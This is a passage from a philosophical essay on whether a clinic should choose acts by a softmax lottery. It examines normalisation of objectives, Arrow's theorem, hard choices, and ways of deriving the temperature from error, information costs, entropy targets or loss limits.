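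The same thing happens on a small scale in the clinic. With C available, the odds favour B over A by 1.4 to 1. If C drops out and the staff normalise again, A and B tie, because welfare favours A by one full range and promise-keeping favours B by the same amount.

A broad method removes the circularity because the unit stays fixed from one menu to the next. But it requires the clinic to know the distribution of scores over every menu it might face. MacAskill and his co-authors admit that an agent will often have little idea of this distribution. They reply that they are stating what makes a choice correct, which need not be a procedure anyone can follow. But a lottery rule is a procedure, and the clinic can't draw an act without a number for the unit. It could get a stable unit by estimating the spread from a year of past menus, but people could disagree about which year to use.

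### Giving each objective an equal say

MacAskill and his co-authors argue that a principle of equal say can decide between range and variance normalisation. Under this principle, theories in which the agent has equal confidence should have equal influence over her decisions. Range normalisation gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into only two classes. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation treats the lie as being as bad under the theory that forbids lying as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the rule against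 lying were one in a hundred million.

Variance normalisation reduces this imbalance, because most acts under such a utilitarianism lie close together and only a few are near the extremes. A geometrical argument also supports it. A theory's scores for n acts define a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all acts equally has no influence on the decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest point where all scores are equal. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving all theories the same distance gives them the same variance. If one instead measures distance by the largest deviation on any single act, the argument leads to range normalisation. MacAskill and his co-authors think straight-line distance is the most natural choice but don't claim that this settles the matter. A separate argument, which compares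 how much a theory gains by its own standard from a tiny increase in the agent's confidence in it, also leads to variance normalisation.

This is reasonable for conflicting theories but suits the clinic less well. An agent who is unsure between theories can weight them by her confidence in each, and normalising them keeps their arbitrary units from distorting those weights. The clinic's manager is certain that welfare and promise-keeping both matter, so she has no degrees of confidence to use as weights. If she normalises with equal weights, she is in effect making the moral claim that the typical difference in welfare matters as much as the typical difference in promise-keeping. That claim would be hard to accept if the patients had agreed in advance that the clinic might move their appointments. MacAskill and his co-authors report a similar objection to their own principle, that one can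 be unfair to a person but not to a theory.

### What rankings alone can support

Someone who trusts neither exchange rates nor normalisation might discard the sizes of the scores and keep only the order in which each objective ranks the acts. In *Dutilitarianism* (2025), Peterson applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to this case, with moral theories in place of voters. Seidel sets out the argument. Peterson asks for a combined theory that satisfies four conditions:

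- Ordering: it ranks all the acts, leaving no two unranked, and the ranking is transitive.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: its ranking of two acts depends only on how the basic theories rank those two.
- Dominance: if every basic theory ranks one act above another, so does the combined theory.
- Nondictatorship: no basic theory has its strict rankings prevail in every case, whatever the others imply.

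With three or more acts and at least two basic theories, no general procedure for combining the rankings satisfies all four conditions. Any procedure that satisfies the other three has a dictator, so a supposed compromise between utilitarianism and an ethics of duty would always match the verdicts of one of them.

The clinic's totals escape this result because they use the sizes of the differences. Suppose B's promise-keeping score fell from 2 to 0.5. Each objective would still rank A, B and C as before, but B's total would drop from 4 to 2.5, below A's. This breaks the independence condition, and it seems entirely reasonable, since B now keeps far fewer promises. So the theorem is no objection to adding scores that share a unit. It shows how little the clinic can do without one, at least if it wants a ranking. (Some lotteries, such as the random-dictator rule, need no common unit.)

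Peterson concludes that anyone who wants a compromise should give up the part of the ordering condition that requires every pair of acts to be ranked, and accept that some acts are right to a degree. Seidel denies that the theorem forces this, because two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ over what makes acts right. A combined theory might match utilitarianism in every case while holding that, where the duty theory gives the same verdict, the act is right because of the duty. On this reading, the "dictator" is only a perfect predictor, like a voter who always happens to back the winner. Seidel also points out that utilitarianism and duty ethics are families of theories. The theorem gives each combination a dictator, but it might be a utilitarian theory for one combination and a duty theory for another.

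These replies may save the idea that both considerations make acts right. But they would be little help to a patient whose appointment the clinic breaks whenever welfare favours doing so, even if the clinic credits promises when the two objectives agree. Seidel makes what seems a stronger point only in a footnote, which is that many serious moral theories, especially about population size, already violate the independence condition because they assess all the options together. Giving up that condition would block the theorem and leave the ranking complete.

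### When neither act is better and they are not equal

Peterson would rather give up completeness, and other philosophers reject it for reasons unrelated to Arrow. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, and she calls such options "on a par". Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, draws on her work to ask whether artificial agents can recognise a hard choice, in which neither option is better and the two are not equal. Wang calls these options incommensurable. The term applies to the options rather than the objectives behind them, since options that serve very different objectives are often easy to compare, as with preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

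The usual test for a hard choice is to improve one option slightly. Sartre's student cannot say whether joining the Free French forces is better or worse than staying with his mother. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better option. But he would still be torn if he learned that he could do slightly more against the Nazis than he thought, so the options were not equally good.

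If one promise point counts as one healthy year and no compromise is available, A and C both total 3, and softmax gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The test casts doubt on whether this even split represents a hard choice. Suppose A+ is A with another tenth of a healthy year, about five weeks. At T = 1, softmax chooses A+ over C 52.5 per cent of the time. At a temperature of a hundredth of a year, it chooses A+ almost always.

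The shift to 52.5 per cent is small, and much closer to the student's state of mind than a maximiser's switch from a toss-up to certainty. But softmax also chooses A+ over plain A 52.5 per cent of the time, even though A+ is just A with five more healthy weeks and nobody is torn between them. The probability depends only on the gap in total score, so it can't distinguish a slight but obvious improvement from a choice between things that are hard to compare. Equal probabilities wouldn't represent a hard choice either, because they mean that the options have equal scores, and the options in a hard choice are not equally good.

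Wang makes this point more generally about multi-objective optimisation, in which engineers make a system pursue several objectives at once. One method combines the objectives into a single weighted sum. Self-driving cars choose their paths this way, and engineers tune the weights for safety, comfort and progress in test scenarios. A single score ranks every pair of options, so it cannot represent a hard choice. Softmax on combined scores has the same limit. Peterson's own lottery does too, because moral force is a number, although *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* denies that the consequences of acts form a complete ordering.

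The other method, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate and rejects an option only if another is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Wang's example is a study of how far a donated liver should travel. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, discarded those that failed this test, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. In the clinic example no option fails the test, so A, B and C would all remain. But options can remain whether they are equal, on a par or far apart in value, so Wang concludes that this method can't identify hard choices either.

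This holds for systems built as pure optimisers. Wang treats advanced language models separately, since they can at least describe a choice as hard. A system could also keep a range of exchange rates instead of one. If the staff can say only that a promise point is worth between half a healthy year and two years, then C is worth between 1.5 and 6 years against A's 3. Applying softmax at each rate gives A anywhere from 4.7 to 81.8 per cent against C, and five more healthy weeks raise those limits only to 5.2 and 83.2. A wide range that hardly changes after a small improvement is a much better sign of a hard choice than a single 50 per cent. Using a range of rates also shows that the clinic's original menu was not a hard choice, because B does at least as well as both A and C at every rate in the range.

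But the clinic has to reduce the range to one probability before it can draw an act. This is harmless for trivial choices, such as Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where picking arbitrarily seems entirely appropriate. A coin toss often seems unfitting in a case like the student's. Chang and Wang both hold that people can resolve such choices by deliberating until they prefer one option, without learning any new facts. Wang thinks artificial agents could at best pick arbitrarily, because resolving a hard choice would require them to modify their own objectives, and it is unclear whether anyone should want that. The clinic's system could instead refer hard choices to the staff, although Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings.

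A minority of philosophers deny that there are hard choices in this sense. They think that either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and the agent doesn't know which. Wang disagrees but gives no argument. If the minority is right, r has a true value, and the range from a half to two reflects the staff's uncertainty about it.

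## Temperatures derived from uncertainty, noise or the cost of deliberation

If a kept promise is worth a definite number of healthy years but the staff don't know the number, how much they should randomise might depend on how uncertain they are. Several derivations of the softmax rule similarly treat the temperature T as a fact about the chooser, such as how noisy her judgement is or how much value she gives up to get information. This gives T a source and a unit, which it lacks if we simply set T = 1. But these derivations may still not give the clinic a reason to choose its acts at random.

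### Errors in the scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare things by impressions that vary from one moment to the next. Economists call models of this kind random utility models. Suppose the clinic's manager has an impression of each act that equals its score plus a random error, and she does whichever act gives her the best impression. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which means that the chance of an error no larger than x is

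exp(−exp(−x/T))

At this stage T only measures how large the errors tend to be.

Now take one act, i, and suppose that her impression of it is x. She chooses i if her impressions of all the other acts are below x. For act j this requires an error below x − u(j), which has a probability of exp(−exp(u(j)/T)·exp(−x/T)). Because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply. Multiplying them by the probability density of an impression of x for act i gives

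(1/T) · exp(u(i)/T) · exp(−x/T) · exp(−Z·exp(−x/T))

where Z is again the sum of exp(u(j)/T) over the whole menu. Integrating over all values of x leaves exp(u(i)/T)/Z, which is the softmax rule.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley. The standard deviation of a Gumbel error is π/√6 times T, or about 1.28 T, so anyone who can estimate the size of the errors can calculate the temperature. (The average error is above zero, but it is the same for every act, and softmax ignores a shift.)

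If the manager's errors in estimating healthy years have a standard deviation of half a year, T is about 0.39 years. On welfare alone, she then chooses A with a probability of 92.8 per cent, B with 7.1 per cent and C with 0.04 per cent. Measured in months, the standard deviation is 6 and T is about 4.7. The probabilities stay the same because changing the unit rescales the errors, and therefore T, by the same factor as the healthy years.

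### How much depends on the kind of error

Thurstone assumed normal errors. With two acts, this makes little difference when the gap between them is small. If one act leads by a point, the manager chooses it 73 per cent of the time with Gumbel errors at T = 1, and 71 per cent of the time with normal errors of the same standard deviation. But with a ten-point gap, she would choose the worse act about once in 22,000 decisions with Gumbel errors, and less than once in 50 million with normal ones. That difference matters if ten points stand for a serious wrong, and it is hard to tell from a record of everyday choices which figure is right.

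Yellott proves that some other error distributions also lead to Luce's rule when people choose between two options, but that only the Gumbel does once menus of three are included. He also derives the Gumbel from a weaker condition, that duplicating every option the same number of times should leave the overall probabilities unchanged, as it does under softmax. Among models with independent errors from one distribution, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this. The condition is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone's errors follow a Gumbel distribution, and Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, see no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming so.

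The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for the clinic. A mistake about the exchange rate r moves the totals of B and C together, since both acts keep some promises. Suppose every rate from a half to two is equally likely. C's total, 3r, then has a standard deviation of 1.3 healthy years, which would make T about 1. At that temperature and the average rate of 1.25, the clinic would choose A or C 41 per cent of the time. Yet B is best, or ties for best, at every rate in the range, so the staff can be quite sure about what to do even though they are very unsure about the totals.

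Shared errors also explain part of the problem with duplicates. If the staff have misjudged A by letter, they have misjudged A by telephone by the same amount, so A has only one chance of being overestimated instead of the two it would have if the errors were independent.

### Acting on uncertain scores

Thurstone's chooser always picks the option that seems best to her rather than randomising, even when her errors are independent and Gumbel-distributed. Her choices look random only to an observer who knows the true scores but can't see her errors. A higher temperature means she chooses wrongly more often, so she would presumably prefer a lower one.

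Helzner uses the softmax parameter to measure how reliable a decision maker is. In a small demonstration, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each handled insurance claims and bets on urns while Helzner varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Helzner detected an effect on the measure in two of the four combinations of model and task. So the temperature fitted to an agent's choices need not track the randomness someone has added to the agent.

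A clinic that uses softmax to acknowledge its own uncertainty adds random error to the error already in its estimates. Suppose one act really is a point better than another, and the staff's estimates have Gumbel errors with T = 1. If the staff always choose the act with the higher estimate, they choose the better one 73 per cent of the time. Applying softmax at T = 1 to the same estimates lowers this to 66 per cent.

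Icard (2019) argues in *Why Be Random?* that an agent who can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world can calculate an expected score for each act. A lottery over the acts can't beat the highest expected score, just as it can't beat the highest score when the scores are known. His example is a driver at an empty intersection who would like to pass a stop sign but worries about a hidden patrol officer. However unsure she is about the officer, tossing a coin can't be better than both stopping and driving on. At most it can tie with them, which gives her no reason to prefer it.

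Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, looks for a justification for randomising in theories that don't require exact probabilities. Suppose act X scores 4 points if the flu season is severe and 0 if it is mild, act Y scores the reverse, and the staff know only that the chance of a severe season is between 30 and 70 per cent. The expected score of either act could be as low as 1.2, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected score of 2 whatever the chance is. An agent who goes by the lowest possible expected score will therefore strictly prefer the coin. Once it has landed, though, she faces a lowest expected score of 1.2 again, whichever act it selected, so she would prefer to toss it again. Zollman concludes that randomising is hard to justify without accepting consequences of this sort. Even an agent who accepts them gets no temperature from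 the argument, because the even odds in this case come from the way the two acts' scores offset each other.

### Matching the chance of being best

We can also read the Gumbel derivation with the estimates fixed, so that each act's true score equals the staff's estimate plus an independent Gumbel error. By the same calculation, an act's softmax probability is then the chance that it is the best act on the menu. For the combined scores of 3, 4 and 3 at T = 1, B has a 57.6 per cent chance of being best, and A and C have 21.2 per cent each.

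Probability matching means choosing each act with the probability that it is best. It resembles Peterson's parallel between belief and action, since the clinic's behaviour would reflect its doubts. But it is worse than always doing B, even at finding the best act. Always doing B picks the best act 57.6 per cent of the time, while probability matching picks it with probability 0.576² + 0.212² + 0.212², or about 42 per cent.

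A matching agent also ignores how much better or worse the acts might be. If X has a 90 per cent chance of being one point better than Y and a 10 per cent chance of being a hundred points worse, the agent does X nine times out of ten, even though the expected score of X is 9.1 points below that of Y.

The case for matching is stronger when a choice teaches the agent something she can use later. Icard gives the example of a diner who knows one good dish but will find any better dishes on the menu only if she sometimes orders something else. He mentions an influential suggestion to choose each dish with a probability proportional to how good she expects it to be. The statistician William Thompson had proposed probability matching for problems of this kind in 1933. Under Thompson's method, choices become less random as evidence comes in, whereas softmax at a fixed temperature keeps choosing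 worse options after the agent has learned that they are worse.

Suppose the clinic knows that B scores 4 and is considering a new timetable, D, which is equally likely to score 5 or 2. One trial would show which. D's expected score is 3.5, so the trial loses half a point on average. If D scores 5, the clinic gains a point on every later day, so the expected gain is half a point per remaining day. The trial raises the expected total score if at least two days remain after it, and lowers it if held on the last day.

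Even so, this is an argument for trying D on the first day, which doesn't require a lottery. Icard's general argument covers whole plans as well as single acts, so an agent who could work out the best plan of experiments would just follow it. Matching is useful when nobody can work out that plan, because it is easy to carry out and gives every option that might be best some chance of a trial.

Icard's more robust reason for randomising is limited memory, which makes randomising useful even to an agent that can work out the best act without effort. For example, a system has to call two patients, one on each of two days, but keeps no record of its calls. If it follows any fixed rule, it calls the same patient twice, but if it tosses a fair coin each day, it reaches both patients half the time. This doesn't help to choose a temperature, though, because the two calls have equal scores and softmax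 would give them even odds at any T.

Learning can justify some randomness in choices about welfare, since a trial can reveal how many healthy years a timetable yields. It is harder to see what the clinic could learn about the conflict between welfare and promises, because breaking appointments will not reveal how many healthy years a promise is worth. The patients harmed by a trial are also often not the ones who benefit from what the clinic learns, which matters much more in a clinic than in a restaurant.

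### The price of information

Matějka and McKay model what economists call a rationally inattentive agent, who doesn't know the scores and incurs a cost to learn about them. She has beliefs about which situations are possible, decides what to investigate, and then does the act with the highest expected score given what she has learned. Her cost is T times the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when many possibilities are equally likely. An agent who incurs a fixed cost for each yes-or-no question has costs of this kind, because the expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in entropy.

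Matějka and McKay prove that if she investigates in the way that best repays its cost, her probability of choosing act i, when the true scores are u, is

P(i) = P0(i)·exp(u(i)/T) / (sum of P0(j)·exp(u(j)/T) over the menu)

P0(i) is her probability of choosing i before she investigates anything, averaged over all the situations she considers possible. It follows from her beliefs and the cost of information, so she can't choose it freely. If her beliefs don't distinguish between the acts, the P0 terms are equal and cancel, which leaves ordinary softmax.

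T is therefore the amount of score given up per unit of information. A yes-or-no question with even odds yields about 0.69 units. If answering one takes staff time that could otherwise have produced a tenth of a healthy year, T is about 0.14 healthy years. If the staff switch to measuring in months, T and the scores grow by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. But if the gains themselves grow twelvefold and the same staff time could still have produced only a tenth of a healthy year, T doesn't change, and the agent investigates more and makes fewer mistakes. The averaging clinic could not tell these two cases apart from its numbers alone, but here we can because we know where T comes from.

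(This holds if the agent can buy as much information as she wants. If she has a fixed amount of attention, its value rises in proportion to the stakes, so T rises too, and higher stakes don't make her more careful.)

In this model, an agent who knows in advance that A by letter and A by telephone have the same score treats these duplicates as one act, and the two versions share the probability that A would have had alone. Adding a different kind of act can make an existing act more likely, because the new act may make it worth investigating a situation that the agent would otherwise have ignored. With independent Gumbel errors, adding an act always lowers the probabilities of the existing ones.

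The agent's prior beliefs can matter more than the scores. Suppose a patient asks for an early slot. Moving other appointments would be either one point better or one point worse than keeping the timetable, and each unit of information subtracts one point. Solving for P0 gives the following results.

| Chance beforehand that moving is better | Overall probability of moving | When moving is better | When moving is worse |
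| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third column, the scores and the temperature are the same in every row, but the clinic makes the right change 73 per cent of the time in the first row and 16 per cent in the second, and it doesn't investigate at all in the last. A patient with an urgent need does badly if she resembles patients whose needs usually aren't urgent. These mistakes are efficient given the cost of investigating, but she could reasonably complain that the clinic still owed her a proper investigation.

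Investigating takes time that the staff could spend on patients, which gives a moral agent a good reason to stop at some point, but no reason to choose at random. In the model, the randomness comes from what she happens to learn, and she then does the act that looks best. The clinic already has its scores of 3, 4 and 3, so it has nothing left to investigate, and an agent in the model would do B.

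The exponential form again depends on a particular assumption, here that the cost of information is measured by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other measures, and for given prior beliefs, the choice probabilities can match those of any random utility model with additive errors. An agent whose costs don't follow the entropy measure would still be rational to accept some mistakes, but those mistakes might not follow a softmax rule.

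### A penalty for leaving the default

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), Ortega and Braun begin with how the agent would behave if she didn't deliberate. This default policy, p0, gives each act a probability. Changing it takes effort. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were, that it is higher when they were less probable, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. The agent then chooses the probabilities p that maximise

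(sum of p(i)·u(i)) − T·(sum of p(i)·ln(p(i)/p0(i)))

The first sum is her expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her policy from the default, and T is the amount subtracted from her expected score for each unit of divergence.

To find the best policy, write

q(i) = p0(i)·exp(u(i)/T) / Z

where Z is now the sum of p0(j)·exp(u(j)/T) over the menu. Taking logarithms gives u(i) = T·ln(q(i)/p0(i)) + T·ln(Z). Put this in place of u(i) in the quantity she maximises, and the p0 terms cancel:

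T·ln(Z) − T·(sum of p(i)·ln(p(i)/q(i)))

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so the best policy is q.

The formula has the same form as Matějka and McKay's, but here the default comes from outside, whereas their P0 follows from the agent's beliefs. As T approaches zero, the agent chooses the best act that the default allows, and as T grows, she returns to the default. If the default gives every act the same probability, the result is ordinary softmax, so using ordinary softmax assumes that the clinic would pick at random from its list if it didn't deliberate. That assumption contributes to the earlier problem with long menus, since a random pick from a list with a thousand bad timetables is nearly always bad. A default could instead give each permitted act one share, however many descriptions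 it has, and give forbidden acts zero probability, which rules them out at every temperature.

The choice of default has large effects on the clinic's combined scores of 3, 4 and 3:

| Default for A, B, C | T = 5 | T = 1 | T = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 31.0%, 37.9%, 31.0% | 21.2%, 57.6%, 21.2% | 0.7%, 98.7%, 0.7% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 9.8%, 11.9%, 78.3% | 8.5%, 23.2%, 68.3% | 0.6%, 94.3%, 5.1% |
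| 80%, 10%, 10% | 78.3%, 11.9%, 9.8% | 68.3%, 23.2%, 8.5% | 5.1%, 94.3%, 0.6% |

At T = 1 the clinic does C about two thirds of the time if it has usually kept its appointments, and A about two thirds of the time if it has usually broken them. The default has the same effect as adding T·ln(p0) to each score. A default that makes C eight times as likely as B adds 2.1 points to C's score relative to B's at T = 1, and 10.4 points at T = 5. The moral scores of B and C differ by only one point, so the default affects the choice between them more than the scores do.

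The default therefore needs a moral defence of its own. Patients may rely on the existing timetable, which is a reason to favour C, but C's promise-keeping score already includes that reason, so a default in C's favour may count the same promises twice. A clinic whose existing practice is just a bad habit has no such reason to keep it. The default makes more sense as a safeguard against faulty scores, and developers who tune language models with this formula use it partly for that purpose.

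Ortega and Braun derive the penalty by analogy with physics, where the work needed to push a gas molecule into part of a box depends on the logarithm of the part's size. They note that setting a coin, a door or a train to a chosen position follows the same pattern, with a different conversion factor for each. The factor for a clinic's decisions would also have to be found empirically. Like the price of information, it would be in units of score, so it would change if the scores were rescaled.

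They also interpret T as search effort. An agent with little time could draw a few acts at random from the default and do the best of those. With equal defaults, the clinic would choose B 33 per cent of the time after one draw, 56 per cent after two and 70 per cent after three, so two draws do about as well as softmax at T = 1. They prove that the results of the search and of softmax get closer as the number of draws grows, but with many draws both choose the best act almost every time. With few draws, the match depends on the unit used for the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change the outcome of a search, since the agent only needs to know which of the drawn acts is best, but softmax at T = 1 would then choose B 79 per cent of the time.

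The search also shows how the agent could end up with these probabilities without calculating them. Solving for the best trade-off between score and effort would be harder for her than finding the best act. Ortega and Braun avoid this problem by supposing that she doesn't reason about her limits and searches until her resources run out. An observer can then describe her choices with a temperature. The clinic's system, by contrast, needs all the scores to calculate the formula, and once it has them it can find the best act without further search.

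Whatever the reason for the penalty, the formula can't introduce randomness where the default has none. If the clinic's default is always to do C, then A and B have a default probability of zero, and the clinic does C at every temperature. If the clinic thinks that changing an established timetable is disruptive, it can subtract an amount for the disruption from the scores of A and B and do whichever act then has the highest score.

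## Temperatures set by a target or a guarantee

A clinic that can't derive a temperature from its own errors or costs could choose a quantity it understands better and calculate T from that. It might decide how much its choices should gain on average, how random they should be, how much it is willing to lose by randomising, or how far one patient's record may affect the result. In each case T takes its unit from the scores, so switching from years to months doesn't change the choice probabilities. The clinic still has to choose the quantity, though, and some quantities have odd effects when the stakes or the available options change.

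### A required average score

Suppose the clinic wants an average gain of 2.64 healthy years from the welfare scores of 3, 2 and 0. Many lotteries achieve this. Doing A 88 per cent of the time and C otherwise is one, and doing A 64 per cent of the time and B otherwise is another. The principle of maximum entropy selects the lottery with the highest entropy among them, where

H = −(sum of p(i)·ln(p(i)) over the menu)

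The unit of H is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an even three-way draw has 1.10.

To find that lottery, attach a multiplier b to the required average and a multiplier c to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any p(i) makes no difference, so

−ln(p(i)) − 1 + b·u(i) + c = 0

and therefore p(i) = exp(c − 1)·exp(b·u(i)). The first factor is the same for every act, and it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the softmax rule with T = 1/b. For an average of 2.64 healthy years, T comes out at 1, and the entropy is 0.71 nats. The temperature also acquires a meaning: raising the required average slightly lowers the highest possible entropy by 1/T nats per healthy year.

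In months, the target becomes 31.6 and T becomes 12, so the probabilities stay the same. If the staff add a constant to every score, they have to add it to the target too. Keeping the same target causes more trouble when the stakes themselves change. If the gains were 36, 24 and 0 healthy years, an even draw would average 20, so a clinic that required at least 2.64 and then maximised entropy would choose each act a third of the time. It would randomise more because more was at stake. If the gains were 0.03, 0.02 and 0, no lottery could reach the target.

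The argument for maximum entropy is also about inference rather than choice. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, treats the Boltzmann distribution as an inference by someone who knows only a few facts about a physical system. The maximum-entropy distribution is the least biased estimate, "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". That would suit an outsider who knew the clinic's average gain and wanted to guess what it would do tomorrow. But the clinic isn't missing any information about its own choice, and it could exceed the target by always doing A, so it needs a separate reason for wanting entropy.

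One advantage of the method is that it can handle several objectives without a common unit. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, a set of notes, gives the general form, with one multiplier for each quantity whose average is fixed, so the clinic can set one target in healthy years and another in promise points. Suppose it requires averages of 1.5 healthy years and 2.2 points. Only one lottery over A, B and C achieves both, with probabilities of 3.3, 70 and 26.7 per cent. The multipliers are about 1.66 per healthy year and 2.35 per point.

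The ratio of those multipliers is 1.42. The clinic would get the same lottery by counting each promise point as 1.42 healthy years, adding the objectives and applying softmax at a temperature of 0.6 years. So the targets imply an exchange rate that nobody stated. A manager who finds it easier to set targets than to decide how many healthy years a promise point is worth may welcome this, but she should look at the implied rate before accepting the targets. That rate can change from one menu to the next while the targets stay the same.

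### A fixed amount of randomness

The clinic could fix the entropy instead of the average. If it sets H at 0.71 nats, T is 1 when welfare is scored in years and 12 when it is scored in months, and the probabilities are 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent either way. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change them either. An entropy target therefore works on any interval scale, since it doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit.

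An entropy target also works well when there are many options. If one act is best and a thousand others each score five points lower, softmax at T = 1 chooses the best act only 13 per cent of the time. Setting the target at 0.71 nats lowers the temperature until that figure is 93 per cent.

The drawback, as when the clinic scaled its scores to each day's options, is that trivial and grave choices are treated the same if their scores have the same pattern. In general, making a rule independent of the unit conflicts with making it responsive to the stakes. With only two acts, the scores have almost no effect, because the target fixes the probability of the worse act whether that act is worse by a day or by a century.

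A target in nats may even be impossible to meet. No lottery over two acts has an entropy above 0.69, so if C were illegal, the clinic could get closest to 0.71 by tossing a fair coin between A and B. It could avoid this problem by setting the target as a fraction of the highest possible entropy. The original lottery's entropy is 65 per cent of the maximum for three acts. With two acts, the same fraction means choosing the better one 83 per cent of the time. But then the number of available acts affects the target, and therefore how often the clinic should choose an act that is not the best.

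The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ordinarily, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But the method called soft actor-critic maximises reward plus the temperature T times the entropy of the system's behaviour. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) points out that the temperature then has to change to compensate for the rescaling. The size of the rewards differs between tasks and changes as the system improves, so a temperature that works at the start of training may not work later.

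They solved this by setting a target entropy and letting training adjust T, raising it when entropy falls below the target and lowering it when entropy rises above. The self-adjusting version did well on all their simulated tasks without separate tuning for each.

However, they call the clinic's method of forcing the entropy to a fixed value "a poor solution", because the system should explore where the best action is uncertain and be more decisive where good and bad actions clearly differ. They instead fix the average entropy over all the situations the system meets and let the entropy vary between situations.

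The clinic could do this too. Suppose that on half its days the acts gain 3, 2 and 0 healthy years and on the other half 0.03, 0.02 and 0. One temperature for all days, set so that the entropy averages 0.71 nats, comes to about 0.45 healthy years:

| Gains of A, B, C (healthy years) | Same entropy every day | Same average entropy over all days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | 90.1%, 9.8%, 0.1% |
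| 0.03, 0.02, 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | 34.3%, 33.6%, 32.1% |

This is much better. The clinic is now nearly certain to choose the better option when years are at stake and chooses almost at random when only days are, and counting in months still doesn't change the probabilities. But the lottery on a serious day depends on how many trivial days there are. If every day were serious, T would rise back to 1 and A's probability would fall to 70.5 per cent. The clinic would find it hard to explain to a patient why her chances should depend on how many unimportant decisions it makes in the same year. It also needs to know what menus it will face, as it did when it normalised its objectives across menus.

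Recent work still adjusts the temperature but uses different targets. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses nearly the same method as soft actor-critic, also because the scale of the values changes during training. The entropy of its policies cannot be calculated exactly, so it holds a lower bound on the entropy to the target instead.

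Entropy has proved harder to control in language models. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that a constant weight on entropy, which is often good enough for robots and games, failed in one training run. The entropy was steady until step 200, then fluctuated wildly, and performance stopped improving. The paper proposes adjusting the weight to keep the entropy within a band. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simpler rule from He and colleagues, which encourages entropy only when it falls below a threshold.

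The right place for the band or threshold is less clear. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) notes that entropy at the start of training varies widely between models, datasets and sampling temperatures, so no single number suits all. The paper sets the target at a fixed proportion below the starting value, and rewards entropy only on questions the model usually gets wrong.

These engineers want randomness because it helps a system discover better behaviour, and they can judge a target by how well the trained system performs. The clinic has no comparable test for a target of 0.71 nats. If it merely thinks that a conscientious agent should be somewhat random, it still has to specify how random, and few people have moral opinions about how many nats are right.

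### A limit on the expected loss

People are more likely to have a view about how much loss they would accept from a lottery. Suppose the clinic will accept an expected loss of up to L compared with always doing the best act.

For any softmax lottery, ln(p(i)) = u(i)/T − ln(Z). Multiply both sides by p(i), add up over the menu and rearrange:

average score = T·ln(Z) − T·H

Z is a sum of positive terms that includes exp(highest u/T), so T·ln(Z) is at least the highest score. (It is also at most the highest score plus T·ln(n), where n is the number of acts, as *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) shows by replacing every term in the sum with the largest.) The entropy H is never more than ln(n). Therefore

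average score ≥ highest score − T·ln(n)

and the clinic keeps its expected loss within L if it sets

T = L/ln(n)

On the welfare scores at T = 1, the average is 2.635, so the loss is 0.365 healthy years. The bound is ln(3), or 1.099, about three times the actual loss. For a limit of one healthy year, the formula gives T = 0.91, where the actual loss is 0.32.

The bound is loose because T·ln(Z) equals the highest score only if the other acts have practically no chance, while the entropy reaches ln(n) only if all acts are equally likely, and these conditions can't both hold. With three acts, the loss is at most 0.46 T, which occurs when both of the others trail the best by about 1.46 T. The clinic could therefore more than double the formula's temperature and still stay within its limit on every menu of three.

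Putting T = L/ln(n) back into the softmax formula gives a simple result. The odds of the best act over an act that trails it by d are n to the power d/L. With three acts and L set at one healthy year, an act one year worse than the best is a third as likely, and an act three years worse is 27 times less likely. This makes the lottery respond to the stakes as the entropy target did not:

| Gains of A, B, C (healthy years) | Entropy of 0.71 nats | Expected loss of at most one year |
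| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | 33.8%, 33.5%, 32.7% |
| 3, 2, 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | 73.0%, 24.3%, 2.7% |
| 36, 24, 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | almost 100%, almost 0, almost 0 |

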